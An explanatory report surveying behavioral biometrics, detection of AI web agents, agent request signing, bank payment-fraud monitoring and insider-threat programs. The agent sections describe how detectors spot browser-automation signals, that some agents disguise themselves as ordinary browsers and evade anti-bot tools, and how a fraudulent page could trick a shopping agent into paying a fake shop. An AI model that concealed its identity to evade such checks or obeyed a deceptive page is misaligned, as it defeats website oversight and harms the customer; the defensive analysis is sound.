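Software can record when each key goes down and when it comes up. The hold time is the time between the two, and the gap is the time from releasing one key to pressing the next. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses such timings from 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords in weekly sessions over eight weeks. Each attempt is represented by a vector, an ordered list of numbers containing the hold times, the gaps and the timings of longer key sequences. An eight-character password gives 42 of these numbers. The template is the average of a person's vectors from enrollment, and software compares each later attempt with it.

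The simplest method measures how far each number is from the template, divides by how much that number usually varies, and adds up the results. Suppose a template has only two numbers: a hold time of 100 milliseconds on the letter "a", which usually varies by 10, and a gap of 150 milliseconds before the letter "t", which usually varies by 30. An attempt with times of 120 and 120 is off by twice the usual variation on the first number and by the usual variation on the second, so it scores 2 + 1 = 3. A stranger with times of 70 and 240 scores 3 + 3 = 6. If the threshold is 4, the software accepts the first attempt and rejects the second. Parkinson and colleagues also tested three machine-learning methods, which use examples to learn what differences matter.

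Passwords are the easy case because the text is always the same. To monitor someone for a whole session, software has to use whatever they type. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, applied models trained on fixed text to ordinary typing. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent to 33 percent, so they built separate systems for fixed and free text.

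Software can similarly measure how fast and how directly someone moves a mouse cursor, how long each click lasts, and each stroke of a finger on a touchscreen. *Touchalytics* (2012), an early work on phones, describes estimates from touch strokes as highly volatile, so some of its tests averaged scores over several strokes. Averaging gives better evidence but delays the decision, and a thief can use the phone in the meantime.

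Phones also contain motion sensors. The 2025 test in *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, by Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, used recordings of people picking up a phone and raising it to take a selfie. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing*, by Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues (2026), uses the phone's system logs instead of movement data. These logs record nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth connections and battery charging, which reflect the owner's routine.

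### What a 3 percent error rate means

A matcher can wrongly accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or wrongly reject the real user (a false rejection). In the terms of the previous section, these are a missed detection and a false alarm. A stricter threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

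Suppose a matcher with an equal error rate of 3 percent checks an office worker once a minute during an eight-hour day. The worker would fail about 14 of the 480 checks. If every failure locked the screen, the worker would have to log in again about every half hour. An impostor would have a 97 percent chance of failing the first check.

A more tolerable system would wait for three failures in a row before raising an alarm. If the checks were independent, the real user would trigger an alarm only about once every 80 working days, and an impostor would still have a 91 percent chance of failing the first three checks. A company with 1,000 such workers would get about a dozen false alarms a day, probably far more than the number of actual account thefts.

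The checks are not independent, though. Somebody who is tired, has hurt a finger or is using an unfamiliar keyboard will probably fail many checks in a row. In the extreme case, the user fails every check on 3 percent of days and none on the others. The average number of failures is the same as before, but waiting for three failures in a row no longer helps, and the user is locked out about one day in 33.

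Correlation also helps some impostors. If 3 percent of strangers happen to type much like the owner, they can pass all day, whereas an impostor facing independent checks would almost never pass ten in a row (the probability is 0.03^10). A first failed check multiplies the odds that somebody else is typing by 97/3, or about 32. Because the checks are correlated, a second failure a minute later multiplies the odds by much less.

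Dibya and colleagues multiply the EER of their password check by that of their check on ordinary typing and get a 0.38 percent chance that an impostor passes both. As they state openly, this assumes the two checks are independent. But a stranger whose rhythm resembles the owner's when typing a password may well have a similar rhythm when typing an email.

The same problem affects how much a study can prove. Parkinson and colleagues had 94,894 usable typing samples, but from only 85 people. They calculated margins of error by resampling people instead of single attempts, because a person's hundredth attempt adds much less information than a new person would.

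An organization would rarely choose the threshold that gives the EER. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026), on a sensor glove for typists, therefore also reports the false rejection rate when only 0.1 percent of impostors get through. A threshold that strict can reject many genuine attempts. When Parkinson and colleagues allowed a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, the best of their four methods rejected about 80 percent of genuine attempts.

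### Results with volunteers

The table compares recent tests. In all of them, the impostors were other people in the data, who typed or moved as usual without trying to imitate anyone.

| Study | Behavior in each check | Users | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues | One password, in the week of enrollment | 85 | EER 14.6% to 27.2%, depending on method |
| Dibya and colleagues | One 16-character phrase, in data covering 110 days | 133 | EER 3.77% |
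| Dibya and colleagues | Ordinary typing | 75 | EER 10.05% |
| Gupta and colleagues | One phone pick-up | 86 | False acceptance 4.7%, false rejection 10.9% |

The two password results differ widely, at least partly because the studies were set up differently. Dibya and colleagues trained their system on earlier sessions from the people they later tested, while Parkinson and colleagues trained their models on one group and tested them on another. Everyone in the first data set also typed the same phrase, "greyc laboratory."

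The system with the 3.77 percent EER used the day and time as well as typing. Of its 231 features, the day of the week was the most important and the hour of the day was sixth. Dibya and colleagues take this to mean that people type differently on a Monday, when they are tired, than on a Friday. A simpler explanation is that volunteers tended to come in on their own regular days, so the day helped identify them. An impostor could match that feature by logging in on the right day.

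Some results look better than these. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier phone-motion system with an EER of 1.0 percent among 100 people, and Lantzos and colleagues cite a system that combined touch, movement and power use, with an EER of 6.1 to 6.9 percent among 59. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) reports 99.46 percent accuracy in recognizing 50 people from five-second recordings of them blowing on a phone. A language model made the final decision in that test, but a fixed threshold without the model was 99.09 percent accurate.

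Lantzos and colleagues collected normal data from only one phone over one week and reported a false alarm rate below 1 percent. They created the abnormal cases by artificially changing the phone's logs and conditions, so the test doesn't measure how often a second person carrying the phone would go undetected.

Recordings of behavior can also be synthetic. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, a face check wrongly accepted 75 percent of samples from an AI generator, while the pick-up check accepted 2.4 percent. The pick-up check accepted more samples, 4.7 percent, from real strangers who weren't trying to imitate the user, so it seems more likely that the generator was poor at motion than that motion is hard to forge. Adding the motion check to the face check didn't reliably stop synthetic faces. When only the face was synthetic, the combined systems accepted the sample 27 or 90 percent of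 the time, depending on how they combined the two checks.

### When typing changes

People's typing drifts as they practice, tire, age or change keyboards. Parkinson and colleagues measured this drift by keeping each template fixed and testing it against typing from later weeks. Error rates rose steadily for every method. The best method's equal error rate rose from 14.6 percent in the week of enrollment to 25.5 percent seven weeks later, and the worst method's rose from 27.2 to 37.1 percent. On average, the chance of a wrong decision increased by 1.7 percentage points a week.

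A real system could make more errors than these figures indicate, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each length of delay, whereas a company might set one threshold at enrollment and never change it. The volunteers had to switch from university computers to their own in the fifth week, when a COVID-19 lockdown began, but that added only about half a percentage point to the error rate, so it can't account for much of the rise.

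Dibya and colleagues studied a longer period, using recordings from 2009, and found that 66.7 percent of users showed a statistically significant change in how fast they typed the phrase over 110 days. Such a change can be small and need not make one person's typing look like another's. The researchers also ran a simple matcher on this data, and its EER stayed at around 18.5 percent for 90 days. This is hard to reconcile with the steady decline in the eight-week study. Practice may partly explain the difference, since the 2009 volunteers had one phrase to learn and the later group had 40. Together, the two studies support testing old templates regularly more than setting a fixed expiry date.

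The most direct way to update a template is to enroll the person again. Dibya and colleagues recommend ten typing sessions, about five minutes in total, for a good template. That is little time for one employee, but it adds up across a large company that repeats it every few weeks. The organization also needs other proof, usually a credential, that the right person is typing during re-enrollment.

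Software can instead adjust the template automatically as new typing comes in. Retraining a whole neural network on recent data can make it lose what it learned earlier, so Dibya and colleagues kept most of theirs fixed and adapted only a small part containing 512 adjustable numbers. They kept ten versions of this part, repeatedly discarding the worse ones and making variations of the better ones. This took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. Tuning the system by hand took 10 hours and reached an EER of 4.38 percent, so the additional 990 hours lowered the EER by about 0.6 percentage points.

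Automatic updating can also let an impostor's typing gradually become part of the template, a weakness of any baseline that adapts to its user. Dibya and colleagues penalized versions of the template that moved too far from the original, which limits the damage but also limits how much the system can adapt to real changes in the user's typing.

### People, bots and agents

Websites have tried for decades to tell people from bots, programs that follow a fixed script to do things like copy pages or create accounts. Many use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, or watch how the visitor moves the mouse. AI agents complicate the distinction because they use a language model to read each page and decide what to do next, often to carry out a person's request.

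In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors built to tell people from bots would classify agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out ten kinds of web task, including filling in forms and logging in. They trained four detectors on human and bot sessions, then had each detector label the agent sessions "human" or "bot," with no other option. Two neural networks labeled 39.1 and 34.5 percent of the agent sessions human, a third method labeled 30.0 percent human, and the fourth labeled none human.

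The researchers then added "agent" as a third possible answer and trained new detectors on examples of all three. In 30 runs with three kinds of model, the new detectors found every agent session in the test data, about 154 per run.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two-class detectors fail because they have no category for agents. Their results only partly support this. The fourth detector had the same two categories and still caught every agent. They discount its success because it relied on coincidental signs such as missing scroll events, yet their three-class detectors depend on much the same signs. They also acknowledge that a two-class detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labeled them that way. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from including agents in the training data. A separate category is still useful to a site that wants to block bots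 but admit some agents, such as one that buys things for a customer.

The detectors picked up how the agent controlled its browser, not how Claude reasons. A person using a mouse produces a dense stream of small position reports and clicks that vary in length. The agent used Playwright, a program that issues clicks and scrolls as commands, so it produced few position reports and its clicks were nearly uniform in length. The rate of mouse movements and the variation in click length were enough to identify every agent without mistaking anyone else for one.

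The researchers expected agents to pause while the model worked out its next step, then act in a burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, but removing all four did not change how many agents the detector caught. The detector recognizes the automation software. It would probably react the same way to a simple script that used Playwright without a language model, and the researchers warn that agents that control a browser by other means may go undetected.

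The human and agent sessions also involved different tasks. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so it contained no typing, scrolling or movement between pages. The agents did all of these, so a detector could have scored well just by treating any typing as the sign of an agent. To test for this, Choudhary and colleagues removed every feature connected with the task and kept nine measures of mouse behavior, and the detectors still caught every agent.

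That rules out the most obvious shortcut, but there may be others. The human recordings came from an existing public collection and the agent recordings from the researchers' own setup, and the two systems may well have logged mouse movements at different rates. A fairer test would have people and several different agents do the same tasks on the same pages. The researchers also generated the bot data from statistical assumptions about how bots behave instead of recording real bots, so the finding that detectors mistook about 1 percent of people for bots may not hold on a real website.

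Other evidence suggests that agents can be detected, though they often get through in practice. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six agents visit websites set up to study them, and examined the traces they left in the network connection, the web requests and the browser. These traces distinguished all six from people and from one another, but some of the agents still got past every anti-bot tool in the test. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to identify, perhaps because few ordinary browsers have them. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that repeatable tests of commercial detectors are difficult because access to them is restricted and their setup varies from one website to another.

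### Agents that sign their requests

Few AI agents identify themselves in a way that a website can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, lists 21 with no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

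A browser or program normally names itself in a line of text sent with each request. This name is an appearance in the sense used earlier, since any program can send any name. Some operators also publish the internet addresses their agents use, but companies often rent addresses from a cloud provider, and an address may have had previous users. A separate password for each website would be more secure, but an agent that visits millions of sites can't arrange one with each.

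Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a standard that uses linked key pairs, as hardware logins do. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature. Each signature covers the site or page the agent is asking for, so a dishonest site can't reuse it elsewhere. Websites recognize the operator by the address where it publishes its keys, so it can replace them without losing its identity.

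A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. Somebody who intercepts a signed request may also be able to resend it until the signature expires.

An operator with a bad reputation can drop its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognize them. Switching addresses is an example of Friedman and Resnick's problem of cheap pseudonyms, and a website can likewise limit what unfamiliar addresses may do.

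The proposal belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, excludes several things a website might most want to know. The group will not authenticate the person behind an agent, define a vocabulary for bots' intentions, assign bots reputations or develop ways to spot bots that don't take part. It had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the signature proposal was still a working draft in September. The group has also considered anonymous agents, and the agenda that the IETF (2026) published for a July meeting gave equal time to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication.

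A missing signature is little help in telling people from programs at present, because most agents don't sign and neither do people's browsers. Signatures are more useful for keeping a record of conduct. A website can log what the agents from one address do, compare this month with last month, and limit or block the address if they cause trouble. But one signature may cover many users. ChatGPT Agent's signature shows that a request came from that product, but not which customer made it. If a site blocks the address because one customer used the agent for fraud, it also blocks every other customer who uses it.

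## Monitoring payments for fraud

Unlike a website, which can usually block a misjudged visitor later, a bank often has only seconds to judge a payment, because transfers now arrive almost at once and are hard to get back. In authorized push payment (APP) scams, where the customer sends the money, British banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for reimbursement, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the country's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

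### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer opens her bank's app and asks to send £2,000 to somebody she has never paid before. The bank's software may first check whether this is the phone she registered, whether the connection comes from a familiar place and whether a remote-access program is running. It may also compare her typing and touch strokes with a stored template.

The software next compares the payment with the customer's own history. A £2,000 payment is ordinary for someone renovating a house but very unusual for a student who rarely spends more than £60. The software may also detect that she raised her payment limit an hour ago or emptied a savings account into her current account.

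Banks can also check the payee's account. British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. Her bank may know whether its other customers pay that account and whether any of them complained. The receiving bank knows more, such as how old the account is and whether money leaves it within minutes of arriving. Moving money out that quickly is typical of a mule account, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on.

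Software can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared phone or repeated transfers. An account with no complaints against it is more suspicious if it sends most of its money to an account that another bank has frozen.

A model trained on past payments that the bank labeled fraudulent or genuine combines these features into a risk score. Ideally, the score is the probability that the payment is fraudulent. If one in 10,000 such payments is fraudulent, the evidence has to multiply the odds of fraud by about 300 to raise the probability to 3 percent. The bank then uses the score to decide whether to approve the payment, delay it, question the customer or refuse it.

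### Setting the threshold

The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and *C* the cost of stopping a genuine one, which includes staff time, complaints and the chance that the customer leaves. Approving costs *pL* on average and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so the bank should refuse when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

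Suppose stopping a genuine payment costs £50. The bank should then stop a £2,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 50/2,050, or about 2.4 percent, and a £50 payment if it is above 50 percent. If the bank estimates a 3 percent chance of fraud for both, it should stop the larger payment and approve the smaller one.

Questioning the customer is often better than either. Suppose a phone call costs £4 and prevents three-quarters of fraudulent payments, and that honest customers don't mind. The table gives the average cost of each choice for the £2,000 payment.

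| Probability of fraud | Approve | Call the customer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2.00 | £4.50 | £49.95 |
| 3% | £60.00 | £19.00 | £48.50 |
| 20% | £400.00 | £104.00 | £40.00 |

With these numbers, the bank should approve the payment if the probability of fraud is below about 0.27 percent, call the customer if it is between 0.27 and 8.4 percent, and refuse the payment if it is higher. The rule works only if the model's scores match actual fraud rates. About three in a hundred payments scored at 3 percent should turn out to be fraudulent, and the bank has to keep checking that they do.

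The probability of fraud at which a bank should refuse a payment also depends on whose losses it counts. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorized payment scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A sending bank that counts only its own £1,000 share would refuse the £2,000 payment at a 4.8 percent probability of fraud instead of 2.4 percent. Before the rule, a bank that reimbursed nobody had little financial reason to stop a scam, and receiving banks had even less.

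Banks seem to have responded to the prospect of reimbursing victims by adding controls. Frontier Economics found that firms outside an earlier voluntary reimbursement code were more likely than its members to report major new controls. At one firm outside the code, that prospect led to a review by the chief executive, then new machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments before releasing them. The firm reported losses about 50 percent below its own forecast.

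### When a thief controls the account

In an account takeover, someone other than the customer gets into an account and uses it. The phone, location, typing pattern and payee may all be unfamiliar within the same few minutes, so monitoring has several signs to detect.

British figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, puts losses from thieves who entered people's online, mobile or telephone banking at £104.4 million in 2025. That was 27 percent less than in 2024 and the lowest since 2014, even though the number of cases rose by 11 percent. Better monitoring may have stopped the larger transfers, but UK Finance also notes that customers tend to use mobile banking for smaller sums, so there is less to take in each transfer.

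Thieves may keep trying even when losses fall. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports that organizations filed more than 220,000 cases with a shared British fraud database in the first half of 2026, a record for a first half, and that account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. These figures count cases filed, regardless of the amount lost.

Some takeovers are harder to spot. A thief tricks a customer into reading out a one-time passcode, then uses it to add the customer's card to a digital wallet on the thief's own phone. The bank's records now show a second phone registered with a valid code, much as they would if the customer had bought a new handset. Open Banking (2026), a British industry body, reports that newer scams increasingly blur the line between authorized and unauthorized fraud.

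### When the customer sends the money

In an authorized scam, the real customer makes the payment on her usual phone, typing the way she always does, so identity checks don't reveal the deception. If a model gives one score for all kinds of fraud, her familiar phone lowers the score of the scam payment and makes the scam harder to catch. A bank therefore needs to estimate the risk that someone is impersonating the customer separately from the risk that someone is deceiving her.

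The Fideuram transfers were very large for a fraud in which a criminal poses as a senior executive. UK Finance recorded 197 such cases in Britain in 2025, with an average loss of just over £28,000. Business accounts are hard to monitor for this kind of fraud because businesses routinely make large payments to unfamiliar suppliers.

Whether a bank can still detect a scam depends on the type of scam. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real business or authority, but a criminal diverts the money, for instance by emailing new bank details in a builder's name. Checking the payee's name against the name on the account can catch this, because the account belongs to somebody else. In other scams, the victim pays the person she means to pay, who never delivers the promised car, investment returns or relationship. The name matches, and an on-screen warning does little because she trusts the payee.

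British losses have moved toward scams of the latter sort. These scams cost victims about £437 million in 2025, up 35 percent in a year. Diverted payments fell from more than half of authorized losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. UK Finance suggests that warnings and publicity helped reduce impersonation scams. That seems plausible, but criminals may also have chosen more profitable methods.

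Slow scams also distort the baseline by adding fraudulent payments to the customer's normal history. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, and the average romance scam involves 9.7 payments. By the time the customer makes a large payment, they have already paid the same payee several times without complaint, which would be reassuring in most other cases.

A customer who is following a fraudster's instructions may still show signs of pressure, such as staying on a phone call throughout the session, hesitating over screens she normally passes quickly, or breaking off to read a message. British mobile networks now send banks real-time signals to help detect such pressure. Each of these signs can also have an innocent cause. For example, a customer may be on the phone with the plumber she is paying.

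Bank staff can sometimes see the pressure on a customer. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two people. But that year, customers made only about 1 percent of Britain's authorized scam payments in a branch and 79 percent through a mobile app.

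For payments in an app, the closest substitute is a phone call from a specialist. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that they often had to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell." The scammer may have coached the victim to lie, so a good specialist asks about the story behind the payment instead of just asking her to confirm it.

Activity in the payee's account is often better evidence of fraud than the customer's behavior, because the criminal has to receive the money somewhere and usually has to move it on. If several unrelated people send large sums to a new account and the money is moved out at once, it is hard to find an innocent explanation. Since the receiving bank became liable for half of each reimbursement, many firms have added monitoring of incoming payments. This helps less with payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, where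 the customer's bank may be unable to trace the money.

### Whether stronger controls reduced scams

UK Finance reports that British losses to authorized scams rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. But Frontier Economics found that losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system, were about 21 percent lower per month in the year after the reimbursement rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

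Both can be right because, as the PSR explains, Frontier Economics dates a scam by the payment, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closes the claim, which can be much later. Refundee, a company that represents victims, had 594 investment cases, which suggest that people take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Many of the losses in the 2025 total therefore began before the rule.

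To allow for late reports, Frontier Economics compared only the losses that victims reported within six months. In 2023, these made up 80 percent of the reported value. If criminals have since moved toward slower scams, the measured losses would fall even if total losses had not changed. Frontier Economics accepts that it cannot judge the effect on long-running scams.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain, because the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with the highest earlier fraud rates improved most, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rule worked. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and weaker firms had more room to catch up. Even if the rule did cause the fall, it prompted warnings, delays, staff training and behavioral monitoring together, so the study can't isolate the effect of monitoring.

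Some scams probably moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £49.9 million in 2024 to £69.6 million in 2025. That increase is much smaller than the fall Frontier Economics measured.

UK Finance's results for the first half of 2026, reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), are less encouraging. Authorized losses rose another 22 percent, to £316 million, and cases rose 25 percent, to 138,345. About 69 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which goods never arrive. Victims tend to notice these fairly soon, so late reporting probably doesn't explain most of the rise in cases. Frontier Economics had already found an increase in the number of scam payments, mainly small ones, in the spring and summer of 2025.

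### Late, missing and wrong labels

Late reports also leave errors in the data used to train fraud models. If a bank retrains its model in December on payments up to November, an investment scam from July may still be labeled genuine, because the victim is waiting for her returns and hasn't reported it. The model then learns that payments like hers are safe. Waiting 18 months would give better labels, but the model would learn how criminals behaved 18 months ago. A bank can partly avoid the problem by training separate models, using recent data for stolen cards and older data for scams that victims take longer to report.

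A bank may never find out for certain whether a payment it refused was fraudulent. It can ask the customer whether the payment was genuine, but a victim who still believes the scammer will say yes. If the bank records every refusal as fraud, a model trained on those records will learn to keep refusing the genuine payments it wrongly blocked before. The bank could get more reliable records by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments and seeing which ones customers later dispute. It would have to limit this to small sums and reimburse the victims, and it would still be knowingly exposing some customers to fraud.

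Complaints can be wrong too. The PSR (2026) reports that British consumers made about 438,300 scam claims between October 2024 and March 2026. Firms judged 301,500 of these to be in scope for reimbursement, and the rest included ordinary disputes with sellers about quality or delivery. The sending firms supply these figures, and the regulator has no data from receiving firms to check them against.

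Some customers falsely report their own purchases as fraud. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5 percent of fraud dollars, about twice their share a year earlier. A bank that believes such a claim trains its model to treat a legitimate-looking purchase as theft. The model would then be learning from the behavior of a real customer on a familiar phone, which is also what an authorized scam looks like.

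### Counting prevented fraud

The trade association UK Finance says the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Losses are fairly easy to check because a customer is missing money, but prevented fraud is an estimate of what would have happened if the bank had approved the payment. UK Finance doesn't explain how its members arrive at that estimate.

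Figures for prevented fraud could be too high for several reasons. If a bank wrongly blocks a £500 purchase and the customer pays with another card without complaining, the bank might count £500 of prevented fraud. If a thief tries a stolen card five times for £400 and the bank refuses each time, it might count £2,000, though the thief may have wanted only one £400 phone. A thief who fails at one bank may also succeed at another.

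The 70 percent share is a poor measure of skill because it also depends on how many clumsy attempts criminals make. Suppose criminals try to steal £1,000 and the bank stops £700 of it. If they then add £1,000 of clumsy attempts, all of which fail, the share rises to 85 percent while customers still lose £300.

Banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorized fraud in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, compared with £870 million a year earlier (UK Finance, 2025). Losses also fell slightly, so criminals may have attempted less fraud. None of these figures includes authorized scams, which are growing.

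A bank could measure prevention more directly by randomly assigning payments to its old and new systems and comparing the fraud that customers report over the following year or more. It would also need to compare how many genuine payments each system stopped, since a system can always reduce fraud by refusing more payments.

### Money laundering and Project Hertha

Labels are even scarcer in money-laundering monitoring, because the criminal is the bank's own customer and nobody complains to the bank. Banks must look for suspicious accounts and report them to a government financial intelligence unit. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* cites an estimate that as many as 95 percent of the alerts from many bank systems are false. That estimate is a rough indication at best, because it comes from a 2024 qualitative study of industry views by Oztas and colleagues.

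Project Hertha, a 2025 experiment by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a payment system could help detect financial crime. Launderers pass money through accounts at many banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. The operator sees every payment in the system but knows much less about each customer than the banks do.

No suitable real data existed, so the researchers simulated it. They trained a generative model on anonymized bank records and used it to create 1.8 million accounts with 308 million transactions over a year, spread across eight imaginary banks. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. In one type, money from many accounts flows into a single account and out again to many others. About 1 percent of the accounts and 0.04 percent of the transactions were criminal.

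Each detector flagged the riskiest 1 percent of accounts. The operator used only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a coded identifier for each party.

| Detector | All criminal accounts found | Known types of scheme | New types of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

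Sharing the operator's scores helped banks find about 12 percent more criminal accounts, or an extra five of every hundred criminal accounts. The gain was greatest for schemes that spread across many banks. The operator's data added little when a scheme used few accounts or relied on cash. Even with the shared scores, roughly half of the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers, since the detectors flagged about as many accounts as there were criminal accounts.

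Detection in the experiment also depended heavily on labels. The operator's model in the table was trained on labeled examples of past schemes and found 39 percent of the criminals. A model that flagged accounts only for being unusual found 6 percent, and 92 to 95 percent of its flags were false.

Real banks would probably do worse. Every criminal account in the simulated training data for known schemes was correctly labeled, whereas most real laundering goes undetected. Experts also designed all the schemes, and the types meant to be new shared features with the old ones, such as sudden changes in behavior and heavy use of cash. Real launderers can study a detector and avoid the features it uses. The BIS Innovation Hub describes the improvement as material but small, and stresses that it would last only if banks kept reporting the results of their investigations.

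### When an AI agent does the buying

All of these methods assume that a person makes the payment. If a customer asks an AI agent to buy her groceries, book her travel and look for bargains, the agent may start paying unfamiliar shops from her account at four in the morning, using a computer in a data center. There is no typing rhythm to compare with hers, and no hesitation that might show someone is pressuring her.

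Suppose half of account takeovers and 0.5 percent of genuine payments come from an unfamiliar device. An unfamiliar device then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 100. If one genuine payment in ten now comes from an agent on a remote computer the bank doesn't recognize, about 10.5 percent of genuine payments come from an unfamiliar device, and it multiplies the odds by less than 5. The bank can't ignore unfamiliar devices when an agent is involved, because a thief can give a stolen card to an agent too.

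Links between accounts also become misleading. Thousands of strangers who use the same agent may share internet addresses and browser settings, much as mule accounts under one criminal's control do. A software update to the agent could change all their habits on the same day, which would look like a coordinated attack in a system designed for people whose habits change gradually and at different times.

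A bank could deal with much of this by keeping a separate baseline for each customer's agent, provided it can recognize the agent. Under schemes that Mastercard and Visa announced in 2025, an agent pays with a token that the card network issues for it to use in place of the card number. The customer can limit what the agent spends, and the bank can cancel the token without canceling the card. But many agents present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers, and if one types in a saved card number, the bank has no token to recognize it by.

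A token shows that the customer let the agent pay, but not that she wanted a particular purchase. A fraudulent web page might trick the agent into paying a fake shop, even though the card, the token and the agent were all genuine. This resembles an authorized scam, except that the criminal has deceived the software instead of the customer. The payee's history would still be useful evidence. If the bank could also see a record of the customer's instructions, it could detect a mismatch, such as a £400 gift card bought for someone who had asked for running shoes under £100.

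Fraud is also harder to define when an agent makes the purchase. The customer might dispute a purchase because a thief made it, a web page deceived her agent, the agent misunderstood her, or she changed her mind. Banks would need to record these separately, or their models would learn to classify an agent's ordinary mistakes as theft. UK Finance's 2025 figures have no separate category for agent purchases.

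## Monitoring employees for insider threats

Banks learn about much of the fraud they miss when customers notice that money is gone. An employer may never notice that someone has copied its secrets, because the originals stay in place. The person who copied them may also have needed to open them for work.

Credential checks do little against an insider threat, the risk of harm from someone with authorized access. An engineer who sells designs to a competitor logs in with her own password and opens files her manager wants her to open. Narrower permissions would limit what she could take, but she needs some access to do her job.

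*Chimera* (Yu, Ma et al., 2025), a method for simulating insider threats, covers malicious employees, outsiders who use an employee's account, and well-meaning staff who make mistakes. Each group leaves different evidence. An outsider often behaves unlike the account's owner, but a malicious employee mostly keeps to old habits and knows which actions look routine. Someone who carelessly pastes a password into a shared document may do it only once, leaving no pattern to find.

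### Record checks and activity monitoring

The US government publishes more about its insider-threat program than most employers do. The program combines two activities that people often confuse. Continuous vetting runs ongoing, mostly automated record checks on people in positions of trust. User activity monitoring records what people do on an organization's computers and networks.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the vetting. It automatically receives records from government and commercial sources and scans them for signs of trouble, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. An arrest, a large unpaid debt or an unexplained foreign trip can produce an alert. Staff check whether the alert concerns the right person and whether it matters. Investigators may then gather more facts, and adjudicators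 decide whether the person keeps the clearance. DCSA has begun trying AI for what an official called "little tiny decisions," which then go to a human, according to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026).

Vetting still depends partly on what people disclose about themselves. Executive Gov reports that contractors under continuous vetting must also submit a new questionnaire every five years.

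User activity monitoring is much more intrusive. A 2014 directive on classified networks requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the contents of emails and chats, and follow a file after someone renames or moves it. Each agency's insider-threat analysts review the results and can combine them with personnel and security files. They can also refer suspected espionage to the FBI.

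| | Continuous vetting | User activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Criminal, financial, travel and other records | Keystrokes, screens, messages and file movements |
| Who reviews it | DCSA staff, then investigators and adjudicators | The agency's insider-threat analysts |
| Example of an alert | An arrest for drunk driving | An employee copies 2,000 files at night |
| What it can easily miss | A spy with a clean record | Theft that looks like ordinary work |

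Record checks mostly reveal possible motives or signs of unreliability, while activity monitoring can detect the harmful act itself. Debt might tempt an employee to sell secrets, but most people in debt never do. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) therefore describes its vetting as a complement to the insider-threat work of the agency that granted the clearance.

### From WikiLeaks to Trusted Workforce 2.0

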